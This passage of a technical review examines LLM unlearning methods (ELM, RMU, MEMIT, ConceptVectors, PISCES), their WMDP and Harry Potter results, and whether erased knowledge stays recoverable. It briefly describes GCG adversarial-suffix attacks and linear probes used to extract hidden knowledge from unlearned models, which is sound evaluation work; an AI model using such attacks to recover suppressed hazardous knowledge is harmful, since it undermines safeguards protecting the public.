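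Suppose that a text about a school sports match ends with "He caught the golden", and only three tokens can follow: "Snitch", "ball" and "ring". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the prompt for an expert on Harry Potter, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and after the novice prompt they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The novice-to-expert ratios are 0.25, 3.33 and 6. With $\eta=1$, multiplying each ratio by the original probability gives 0.15, 1.0 and 0.6. Dividing these by their sum, 1.75, gives new probabilities of about 0.09 for "Snitch", 0.57 for "ball" and 0.34 for "ring".

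"Snitch" was the most likely word and is now an unlikely one. The most likely word is now "ball", a sensible guess for somebody who has not read the books. Where the expert and the novice agree, as they should on most of the grammar in a sentence, the ratio is close to 1 and a moderate $\eta$ changes little. This addresses the problem gradient ascent has with "was born in".

Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the novice prompt could instead describe an "expert in biology", in contrast to an "expert in bioweapons". This should in principle preserve more of the model's knowledge of biology, because a biologist and a weapons specialist would both predict ordinary biological facts, and the ratio would penalise only the predictions on which they differ.

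The definition is weakened by the fact that experts and novices differ in style as well as knowledge. A model imitating a novice may avoid technical words but still complete a sentence with the right fact, so the ratio partly measures jargon. Multiple-choice tests are useful here because the model can answer with a letter instead of technical words.

### What a large exponent does

In the example, raising $\eta$ changes the target as follows.

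| $\eta$ | "Snitch" | "ball" | "ring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | below 0.000001 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

At $\eta=2$, "ring" has already overtaken "ball", although the original model gave it the lowest probability of the three. As $\eta$ grows further, the original probabilities stop mattering, and the target puts all the probability on the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio, even if that token is odd in context.

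Gandikota and colleagues settled on $\eta=500$. Taken literally as the exponent in the formula, this gives a target quite unlike "the original model minus its expertise". "Ring" would be about $10^{127}$ times as probable as "ball". A fourth token with an original probability of one in a million and a ratio of 7 would be more than $10^{28}$ times as probable as "ring". Even words unrelated to the subject would be affected. If the novice prompt made a token 1% less likely than the expert prompt did, its weight would shrink by a factor of about 150. The practical effect depends on how the training code scales and combines the log-probabilities, which the formula doesn't specify.

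A large exponent may still be useful when the model is very confident. Many models have memorized the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Suppose that after "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four," the original model gives "Privet" a probability of 0.995, with 0.999 after the expert prompt and 0.99 after the novice prompt. If we treat all other tokens as a single token, $\eta=1$ lowers the probability of "Privet" only to about 0.95, because a novice prompt does not stop a model from reciting, while $\eta=3$ lowers it to 0.16. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block and Shakkottai, 2026) describes a related problem: guidance by a classifier can fail to unlearn faithfully when samples are limited and the forget set is sharply concentrated. Its remedy is to flatten the original model's most confident predictions before applying the classifier.

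When Gandikota and colleagues tried lower values of $\eta$, the model forgot less, and its scores on general benchmarks also dropped less. The trained model probably never comes close to the extreme target, because other losses counteract it and training can change only a small part of the network.

### Three losses and a small set of weights

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the predictions of the model in training, at every position of the forget texts:

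$$L_{\text{erase}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\sum_{w}\pi^*(w\mid x)\,\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a passage cut off at some token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training treats the passage's actual next token like any other, making it less likely only if its probability is higher under the expert prompt than under the novice prompt.

Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one has a minimum. Its gradient on the score of token $w$ is $\pi_\theta(w\mid x)-\pi^*(w\mid x)$, which is zero when the model matches the target, so the loss by itself does not cause the endless drift that Zhang and colleagues called catastrophic collapse.

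The retain loss has the same form, but its texts come from the retain set and its target is the original model's predictions. The retain set can contain general text, such as Wikipedia articles, or material close to the erased subject that the developer particularly wants to protect.

The third loss is meant to prevent the gibberish that a model can produce when asked about a subject it has forgotten. Gandikota and colleagues set three goals for an erased model. "Innocence" means that it retains no trace of the knowledge, "specificity" that it keeps everything else it knew, and "seamlessness" that it still writes fluently when a user asks about the erased subject. For seamlessness, they have the original model continue a prompt from the forget set under the novice-weighted formula. They then train the new model on the continuation, with the same kind of target as before. The loss covers only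 the newly generated tokens, so the model does not learn to produce the dangerous prompt itself.

Before the continuation, ELM also inserts a standard sentence that calls the subject harmful and proposes something more fun. This departs from the paper's ideal of a model that behaves as if it had never met the concept, because somebody who had never heard of a virus would not call it dangerous. The fluency loss therefore contains some refusal training, which matters when judging whether ELM's low test scores come from forgetting or from learned avoidance.

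The total loss is a weighted sum,

$$L_{\text{ELM}}=\lambda_1L_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{fluency}}.$$

Training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a low-rank adapter $BA$ added to each chosen weight matrix $W_0$. The matrix becomes $W_0+BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r=4$, training adjusts 32,768 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust almost 17 million. The developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ afterwards, which makes the change permanent and keeps the model at its original size.

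In Zephyr-7B, the adapters go on layers 4 to 7. Earlier research had located much factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and the ELM experiments confirmed that training early layers removed more of it than training late ones. The adapters' rank $r$ made no clear difference. In a later comparison, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* used a rank of 64 and 800 training steps, and tried several weights for the erase and retain losses.

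### Results on hazardous knowledge

Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on four models with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. On Zephyr-7B, they compared it with RepNoise and with the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. RepNoise combines gradient ascent with a loss that turns the model's internal vectors into random noise. Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
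|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.6 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |

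ELM and RMU perform almost equally on Zephyr-7B. ELM lowers the biology score by 0.8 points more than RMU does, and the MMLU score by 0.9 points more. The drop in MMLU varies more between models than between these two methods. ELM lowers MMLU by about two points on Zephyr and Llama 3 Instruct, which are tuned for conversation, and by four or five on the two base models, which are not. A base model may respond less strongly to a prompt such as "You are an expert in", which would make the novice-to-expert ratio noisier, but four models are too few to tell.

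ELM trains on prose, while WMDP uses multiple-choice questions, so these results already involve a change of format. The small loss on MMLU rules out general damage to the model's ability to choose answer letters, but ELM could still have left the facts in place and disrupted that ability for questions that mention viruses.

Two further tests checked whether the models still held hidden knowledge. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the correct answer from the model's internal vectors if they can. For ELM and RMU, the probes did little better than chance at every layer, whereas RepNoise left some knowledge readable, mainly about cybersecurity. The researchers also ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer a question when added to it. GCG found a working 20-token string for the original models within 200 steps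 but none for the ELM models in more than 5,000. These results are evidence against the idea that the ELM models merely learned a shallow refusal. But linear probes detect only what a simple classifier can read, and neither test involves retraining the model, which is a tougher challenge.

ELM scores much better than RMU on fluency, but the measure used does not test whether an answer makes sense. The researchers used a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, to measure the perplexity of answers to WMDP questions, which is low when text is predictable. On Zephyr, ELM scored 10.9, RMU 24.8 and the original model 6.0. Asked how two families of viruses differ in their use for vaccines, the ELM model suggested that alphaviruses were "alpha dominant", called the subject too dangerous and proposed alpha dogs instead. Its answer to a question about an Epstein–Barr virus protein turned to computer viruses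 and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. That answer also speculates about what "the novice writer" knows, which looks like a trace of the prompt that defined the target.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for ELM in *CRISP*, which compares it with their own method of suppressing features found by sparse autoencoders. On Llama 3.1 8B, ELM lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 68.3% to 41.4%, while RMU lowered it to 34.5%. ELM also reduced MMLU accuracy more, from 61.2% to 55.3%, compared with 59.5% for RMU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, ELM and RMU both lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 27.8%, but ELM lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.5 points and RMU by 3.5.

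Ashuach and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate fluency on biological topics from 0 to 2, and ELM's Llama model received 0.25, against 0.56 for RMU and 1.24 for the original. That reverses the ranking by perplexity, probably because a reader notices when an answer about infection turns into a joke. On cybersecurity, however, ELM did better than RMU at both forgetting and fluency with the same Llama model. Ashuach and colleagues had a competing method to promote and may not have found ELM's best settings. Still, their results make it hard to claim that ELM is generally better than RMU, and suggest that ELM needs careful tuning for each model.

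### Removing one loss at a time

Gandikota and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the loss for Zephyr-7B, and these ablations show more about how ELM works than the main results do. In the rows marked "random", they replaced either the erase target with noise or the generated continuations with unrelated Wikipedia text. Perplexity is again measured on answers about the erased subject.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
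|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |

Without the retain loss, MMLU accuracy falls to 23.6%, slightly worse than guessing. The contrast between expert and novice alone therefore does not confine the damage to the concept. Although the erase loss has a well-defined minimum, reaching it on biosecurity passages can ruin the model's predictions everywhere else. ELM depends on retain texts as much as gradient difference does.

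Learned avoidance cannot explain ELM's low scores. The version without the erase loss still trains on continuations that change the subject, and it presumably became good at them, since its perplexity is the lowest of all. Yet it scores 64.8% on WMDP biology, no lower than the original model, so learning to avoid the subject in prose did not lower its multiple-choice score. Removing the fluency loss, which trains the model to change the subject, leaves forgetting slightly stronger than in full ELM.

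With a random erase target, cybersecurity accuracy still falls to 28.7%, close to the result for full ELM. Apparently any target removes this knowledge as long as training disrupts the model's predictions on the forget texts. In biology the random target has little effect, leaving accuracy at 57.9%. So the expert and novice prompts matter for biology, while erasure in cybersecurity may depend mostly on the choice of forget texts, as it does in RMU.

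Gandikota and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly, with biology taking longer than cybersecurity. Rinberg and colleagues tested checkpoints of an ELM model on questions at different distances from the WMDP biology topics. Accuracy near the target dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered. The recovered questions may concern harmless neighbouring facts, in which case later training repairs damage, but if they concern the target itself, longer training weakens the forgetting.

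### Harry Potter again, and the missing baselines

To compare ELM with its predecessor, Gandikota and colleagues returned to Llama 2 7B Chat and Harry Potter. They extended an earlier set of two-option multiple-choice questions to four options. The original model scored 66.4% on this test and 47.0% on MMLU. The released model of Eldan and Russinovich scored 58.6% and 43.1%, RMU 51.0% and 44.2%, and ELM 38.3% and 45.3%. ELM therefore had the largest drop on the Harry Potter questions and the smallest on MMLU.

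The predecessor's result is a clear case of a format gap. Its familiarity score on free-text prompts fell by about 98%, but on multiple choice it lost less than a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The two tests use different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The training labels replaced "Hogwarts" with something ordinary wherever the model might have written it, but they did not train the model to stop recognising "Hogwarts" in a list of options.

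ELM removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on Harry Potter, compared with almost nine tenths on biology in Zephyr-7B. Knowledge of popular novels may be harder to remove because models are also trained on reviews, fan fiction and ordinary conversation about the characters, as well as on the books that supplied the forget texts. RMU's 51.0% is probably not its best result. Gandikota and colleagues trained it with adapters on a different copy of the books, and say that a more thorough search for settings might be needed.

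None of these comparisons includes plain gradient ascent or NPO. RepNoise combines gradient ascent with another loss, so its scores do not show what a sequence-likelihood objective would achieve alone. The researchers left out several other unlearning methods because Li and colleagues had already found them weaker than RMU.

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) tests these baselines on WMDP biology. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 24.0%, and NPO lowered it to 24.7%, both about chance. But they also lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.7% to 26.9% and 23.3%, respectively, so the models had lost nearly all their other knowledge too. Gradient difference produced exactly the same scores as gradient ascent on both tests, as one would expect if both models answered every question with the same letter.

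RMU's collapse to 23.0% on MMLU in the same experiment weakens this argument for ELM. Other teams regularly find that RMU lowers the score by only a point or two, so the RMU settings were probably far too aggressive. A baseline that has destroyed the model also resembles ELM without its retain loss, and the fair comparison is with a carefully tuned NPO that has a retain term.

The decisive experiment would change only ELM's erase loss, replacing the novice-weighted target with NPO. It would keep the same forget texts, retain loss, fluency loss and adapters, and tune both versions to the same MMLU score. If NPO then did as well on WMDP, ELM's definition of the concept would explain little of its success. The random-target result makes that outcome quite likely for cybersecurity and less likely for biology.

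## Editing single concept vectors in MLP weights

ELM specifies what a model should predict, and training determines which weights change. Another approach is to find the weights that hold a concept and damage them directly. The simplest target is a single MLP vector. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified 285 vectors, each holding a concept, in two language models and used them to test unlearning methods. Fine-tuning with gradient ascent or NPO stopped the models from giving their old answers but left the vectors almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

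### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

They found the vectors by vocabulary projection, which ranks all tokens $w$ by the score $\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is an MLP vector and $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the token's row in the output embedding matrix $E$. Multiplying $E$ by $\mathbf{v}$ gives all the scores at once.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and $\mathbf{v}=(1,2)$. If the row for "wand" is $(0.5,1)$ and the row for "kettle" is $(1,-0.5)$, their scores are 2.5 and 0. With an activation of 2, before rescaling, the vector multiplies the probability of "wand" by $e^{5}$, or about 148, and the probability of "kettle" by 1.

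Hong and colleagues call an MLP vector a concept vector if its top tokens clearly belong to one concept. For example, the top tokens of vector 10,513 in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B Chat include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Vol", "Herm" and "wand". "Hog", "Vol" and "Herm" are the first pieces of Hogwarts, Voldemort and Hermione. The researchers also found vectors for Harry Potter, McDonald's and the Olympics in five other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

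The method works better on single vectors than on a layer's whole output. When Geva and colleagues projected whole outputs of GPT-2's MLP layers, people could match only 11.8% of the top tokens to a concept (excluding common function words and punctuation), less than a third of the share for single vectors. The vectors also affect what the model writes, and increasing the weight of just ten of them made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic.

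The projection does not account for how later layers may transform a vector before it reaches the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the projection is less reliable in early layers.

### Building the ConceptVectors benchmark

Hong and colleagues searched Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data. Each model has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP vectors per layer, or 352,256 candidates in total. In every layer, the researchers ranked the vectors by their average score over the whole vocabulary and dropped 30%. This filter is crude because a vector can have a high average by slightly promoting thousands of unrelated tokens.

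About 247,000 vectors per model remained. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the top 200 tokens of each vector centred on a specialised topic. The researchers reviewed the vectors that scored above 0.85 and kept those with a concrete, specific concept. In early layers they mostly found general themes, such as Italian culture, or grammatical ones, such as plural verbs, so they used only middle and upper layers. This left 130 vectors in LLaMA and 245 in OLMo.

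The last step tested whether each vector affects the model's answers about its concept. GPT-4 wrote ten simple questions per concept, and the model answered them. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number in the vector, left all other weights unchanged, and repeated the questions. They did the same with questions about five other concepts. A vector stayed in the benchmark only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept more than the answers about the other concepts, by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of text overlap. The test removed 19.2% of the LLaMA vectors and 26.5% of the OLMo vectors, leaving 105 for LLaMA and 180 for OLMo.

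The benchmark covers countries, sports, technology and brands, as well as more sensitive subjects such as heroin and Nazism. It deliberately leaves out concepts if the search found no selective vector for them. Hong and colleagues argue that the test is still fair because any good unlearning method ought to handle cases where knowledge is easy to locate.

### What the scores measure

The benchmark has three intrinsic measures, which compare the vector before unlearning, $\mathbf{v}$, with the same vector afterwards, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. Let $T$ and $\hat T$ be the sets of their top 200 tokens. Then

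$$J=\frac{|T\cap\hat T|}{|T\cup\hat T|},\qquad \cos(\mathbf{v},\hat{\mathbf{v}})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert},\qquad L_2=\lVert\mathbf{v}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert .$$

The Jaccard similarity $J$ is 1 if the two sets of tokens are the same and 0 if they share no tokens. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the vectors regardless of their lengths, while the $L_2$ distance measures how far the vector has moved.

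The behavioural measures use the ten questions and about nine or ten Wikipedia passages per concept, which the model must continue from the middle. BLEU scores an answer by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for answers that are too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The reference is the same model's answer before unlearning, so a score of 1 means the answer has not changed.

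Neither measure tests whether an answer is correct. Asked which princess Mario often rescues, the original LLaMA model replied in a 14-word sentence ending in "is named Peach". An unlearned model that repeated the sentence with "Daisy" in place of "Peach" would be wrong but still score about 0.92 on BLEU. One that answered only "Peach" would be right but score almost zero. Low scores can therefore overstate both how much a model has forgotten about the target concept and how much unlearning has damaged its knowledge of unrelated concepts.

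### MEMIT as an unlearning method

MEMIT, one of the methods in the comparison, also edits MLP vectors directly, but many at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced it to update thousands of facts at once. Each fact is a triplet, such as (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball), and an edit replaces the object, for example changing "basketball" to "baseball".

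Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the MLP vectors of one layer, and let $\mathbf{k}$ be the list of their activations, so that the layer's output is $W\mathbf{k}$. MEMIT treats the layer as a memory in which $\mathbf{k}$, computed at the last token of the subject's name, is the key and the output is the stored value. It first uses gradient descent to find the change in the model's internal vector that would produce the new object. It then spreads this change over several layers. In each one, it looks for a matrix $\Delta$ that gives the new values for the keys to be edited, $K_1$, while disturbing the output for all other keys, $K_0$, as little as possible:

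$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1-M_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K_0\rVert^2 .$$

Here $M_1$ holds the new values. The solution is

$$\Delta=(M_1-WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad C_0=K_0K_0^{\top}.$$

Nobody knows all the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ from a sample of inputs.

For a single fact, and ignoring correlations between activations, the formula moves the $i$-th MLP vector in proportion to its activation $a_i$ on the subject divided by the average of $a_i^2$ on ordinary text. A vector that is highly active for Harry Potter and nearly inactive on other text will therefore move much further than most, so MEMIT should tend to edit concept vectors without a separate step to locate them.

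To turn an editor into a method for unlearning, one has to decide what should replace the old object. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested several answers. In the "empty response" version, the new object is a meaningless word, "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know". The "max entropy" version has no new object. It projects the model's internal vector at each layer $\ell$ in a chosen set $L$ onto the vocabulary, which gives a probability $D^{(\ell)}_y$ for every token $y$, and makes these probabilities as even as possible by maximising

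$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\sum_{y}D^{(\ell)}_y\log D^{(\ell)}_y .$$

Hong and colleagues collected an average of 47.3 facts per concept from the database Wikidata and applied both versions of MEMIT. They edited four layers, ending with the one that contains the concept vector, so MEMIT could change about 44,000 MLP vectors. MEMIT did not have to find the right layers because the researchers supplied the concept vector's location.

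### Results

The fine-tuning methods used Wikipedia passages on the concept, or the model's own continuations of them, as the forget set. The "MLP only" version of NPO trains only the MLP vectors. KL is a retain term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. The enhanced version of RMU trains the layer that contains the concept vector and the two layers before it.

Needle, a baseline with privileged information, receives the concept vector in advance and adds noise to it. The table shows Jaccard similarity and BLEU scores on questions about the target concept and about unrelated concepts.

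| Method | LLaMA: Jaccard | LLaMA: target | LLaMA: unrelated | OLMo: Jaccard | OLMo: target | OLMo: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.970 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 | 0.969 | 0.148 | 0.059 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 | 0.959 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| NPO with KL, MLP only | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 | 0.968 | 0.205 | 0.279 |
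| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 | 0.998 | 0.135 | 0.271 |
| RMU, enhanced | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 | 0.750 | 0.127 | 0.239 |
| MEMIT, empty response | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 | 0.778 | 0.121 | 0.316 |
| MEMIT, max entropy | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 | 0.592 | 0.053 | 0.319 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 | 0.024 | 0.331 | 0.786 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.988 means that about 199 of the 200 top tokens remain after gradient ascent, compared with about 22 after Needle. RMU's score of 0.999 is less informative because RMU trains layers 5 to 7 in its standard settings, while the concept vectors in LLaMA lie in layers 12 to 27.

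Gradient ascent changes nearly everything the model says, whether or not it concerns the target, and in OLMo it has no selectivity. In LLaMA, Needle preserves 95% of the text overlap on unrelated material, but also more than half of the overlap on the target. Hong and colleagues attribute the remaining target overlap to other weights that hold information about the concept, since Needle alters less than 0.001% of the model. The difference in forgetting is smaller when measured by ROUGE-L. In OLMo, Needle's target score of 0.553 is close to gradient ascent's 0.538 and well below gradient difference's 0.710.

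Which method has the best trade-off depends on how one compares the target and unrelated scores. Hong and colleagues subtract the target score from the unrelated score, which gives Needle a gap of 41 points in LLaMA. They report gaps below 30 for every other method, although their own figures give 31 for MEMIT with maximum entropy. Dividing the scores instead puts MEMIT ahead, because its unrelated score is almost ten times its target score, while Needle's is less than twice. Needle leaves too much knowledge of Harry Potter for a publisher who wants it removed, and MEMIT may damage too much other knowledge for a developer who needs the rest of the model intact. The table has only one setting per method, so it can't show how they would compare at equal collateral damage.

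BLEU scores on unrelated questions are also biased towards Needle, because a model with one altered vector will usually repeat its old answers word for word, whereas a model with 44,000 altered vectors may give the same facts in other words. But MEMIT also makes answers less accurate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on concepts that included five from ConceptVectors, and had a language model judge whether answers were correct. In Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT lowered accuracy to 16.1% of its original level on the target concept, 38% on closely related subjects and 56.9% on MMLU. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 24.5%, 58.7% and 92.8%. The researchers add that MEMIT is poorly suited to erasing whole concepts, because somebody has to list every relation the model knows.

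### How fine-tuning forgets without moving the vector

An MLP vector contributes $a_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the model's internal state, so training can reduce its influence by lowering the activation $a_i$ without changing $\mathbf{v}_i$. This happens to some extent. For ten concepts in LLaMA, the concept vectors' average activation on questions about their concepts fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO.

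*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the explanation by restoring parts of the original model in an unlearned one. Restoring the MLP vectors in every layer recovered almost none of the lost knowledge (scores below 0.001), while restoring the activations and the state of the attention components raised the recovery score above 0.9. Unlearning by fine-tuning seems to change how the model retrieves its knowledge more than it changes the vectors that store it.

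The "MLP only" version of NPO trains only MLP vectors, yet it lowers the target score in LLaMA to 0.245 while moving the concept vector by just 0.012. The forgetting must then come from small changes to many vectors, which also alter the activations in later layers. If all 352,256 vectors moved by 0.012, the combined change, measured as one long vector, would have a length of about 7, compared with 6.5 for Needle's change to a single vector. A method can therefore make a large total change to the MLP weights while changing each vector only slightly.

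The two versions of RMU also show that the intrinsic and behavioural scores are only loosely connected. In LLaMA, the enhanced version lowers Jaccard similarity from 0.999 to 0.722, but the target score falls only from 0.157 to 0.129.

### What Needle's success can show

Needle's advantage is partly built into the benchmark. The benchmark includes a vector only if noise damaged answers about its own concept much more than other answers. Needle then applies the same noise to the same vector and uses the same questions, so some selectivity was guaranteed. The share of candidates that passed the noise test is better evidence of selectivity, because the researchers had chosen those candidates by their tokens alone. About 81% passed in LLaMA and 73% in OLMo, so a clear theme among a vector's top tokens usually predicts a selective effect.

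The kind of damage matters too. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 4,096 numbers moves a vector by about $0.1\times\sqrt{4096}=6.4$, close to the 6.5 reported for LLaMA. The cosine similarity of 0.194 then implies that the original vector had a length of only about 1.3. Needle thus buries the concept vector under random noise some five times as long. In OLMo the noise is more than twenty times as long. (It is also twice as long as a standard deviation of 0.1 would produce. One appendix describes Needle as noise alone, but another reports that the main experiments added gradient ascent, which may account for the difference.)

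At an activation of 2.5, the damaged vector adds random noise with a length of about 16 to the model's internal state whenever a question concerns the concept. With this noise, the model broke off in the middle of "Potter" and produced stray letters when asked which school Harry Potter attends, and it repeated the letter R dozens of times when asked about the Deathly Hallows. These answers show that the vector is active on questions about Harry Potter, but they are much weaker evidence that it stored the name of the school, because enough noise at that point in the model would garble any answer.

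In their one control, Hong and colleagues damaged a randomly chosen concept vector and found that the answers about the target hardly changed. But a vector for the Olympics, for example, is presumably almost inactive on questions about Harry Potter, so adding noise to it would not affect those answers anyway. A stricter control would add noise to a vector that is just as active on the same questions but has no clear theme. Setting the target's concept vector to zero would also be informative, because it removes the vector's contribution without adding anything.

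### A necessary condition for erasure

Hong and colleagues argue that a thorough unlearning method must at least change the concept vectors. They do not claim that damaging one vector erases a concept, and they acknowledge that a vector may hold only part of the knowledge and may also serve other concepts. The intrinsic scores therefore test only a minimum requirement for unlearning. A method that leaves the vectors unchanged fails this test, but passing it does not prove that the concept has been erased.

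A low Jaccard similarity doesn't prove that a concept has been erased. Suppose a developer swaps the concept vector with another MLP vector in the same layer and also swaps the corresponding rows of $W_{\text{in}}$. The layer adds the same terms in a different order, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the concept vector's old position now holds an unrelated vector, so the Jaccard similarity there would be close to zero.

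Whether a developer needs to change the vector depends on whom the unlearning has to withstand. The developer could leave $\mathbf{v}_i$ alone and change the input weights so that $a_i$ is always zero. No prompt could then make the model use the vector, though anyone with access to the weights could still read "Hogwarts" in it. For that vector, this is enough if unlearning only has to withstand users who type questions, but not if the developer publishes the weights, because others could edit the input weights so that the model uses the vector again.

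Gradient ascent and NPO do not reduce the activation to zero. In the benchmark's tests, most adversarial prompts raised the activations of concept vectors again, and Needle and MEMIT were more robust to such prompts than the fine-tuning methods at similar levels of performance on unrelated content. These results are the strongest support for the claim that knowledge remains recoverable when its vector survives unlearning.

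Vocabulary projection finds where a concept can be read, but the model may store it elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing, another localization method, had placed the fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, consider it circular to judge unlearning against locations found by such methods, since this measures only whether two methods agree. They chose the locations themselves when training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and let training on each group's details update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights.

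They then scored how well the size and direction of each weight's change separated the weights that held the forget set from the rest, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods, a variant of NPO, scored 0.515. This variant forgot almost as well as gradient difference restricted to the correct weights, but it damaged the model's general abilities slightly more, and more of the forgotten addresses came back after further training.

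So the main finding holds without vocabulary projection. A model can stop giving an answer even though training has largely missed the weights that held it, and knowing the right weights helps. But the experiment is partly artificial. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's details over millions of individual weights, and they note that ordinary training may not confine knowledge this way. ConceptVectors has the opposite bias, since it includes only concepts that have their own clear vector. Hong and colleagues accept that models often mix several concepts in the same weights, and editing those concepts requires features that can span many vectors.

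## Removing concept features from many weights and from token embeddings

Hong and colleagues obscured one concept vector at a time with noise, but Llama 2's answers about the concept still overlapped with its earlier answers by about half. Other weights evidently hold part of the concept too. Newer methods therefore look for features, which can span many vectors, and remove each feature wherever it is strong.

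### Why one vector is often the wrong unit

The days of the week show how a model can spread one concept over many MLP vectors and also use one vector for many concepts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, studied them with semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). They run a sample of text through the model and record how active each MLP vector of a layer is on each token. This gives a matrix $A$ with one column per token, which they approximate as

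$$A\approx ZY,\qquad Y\ge 0 .$$

Each column of $Z$ describes a group of MLP vectors that tend to be active together, and $Y$ records how active each group is on each token. A feature's direction is the sum of the MLP vectors in its group, weighted by the numbers in the group's column of $Z$.

The features for the seven days of the week share a core of MLP vectors, and each day also has some vectors of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only the vectors specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores of the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6. A developer who wanted the model to forget Thursday would therefore have no good single vector to damage, because damaging a core vector would affect every day, and a vector specific to Thursday carries only part of what the model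 uses to produce the word.

### How PISCES edits a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept Erasure) to remove a feature from every MLP vector that contains much of it. They use sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the output of every MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of feature activations $m_f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from feature directions $\mathbf{w}_f$:

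$$\mathbf{x}\approx\sum_f m_f\,\mathbf{w}_f .$$

Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, so each vector is rebuilt from only a few features. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of its MLP vectors, so the features that make up the outputs should also make up the vectors. PISCES therefore applies the encoder directly to each MLP vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which gives an activation $m_f^i$ for every feature $f$.

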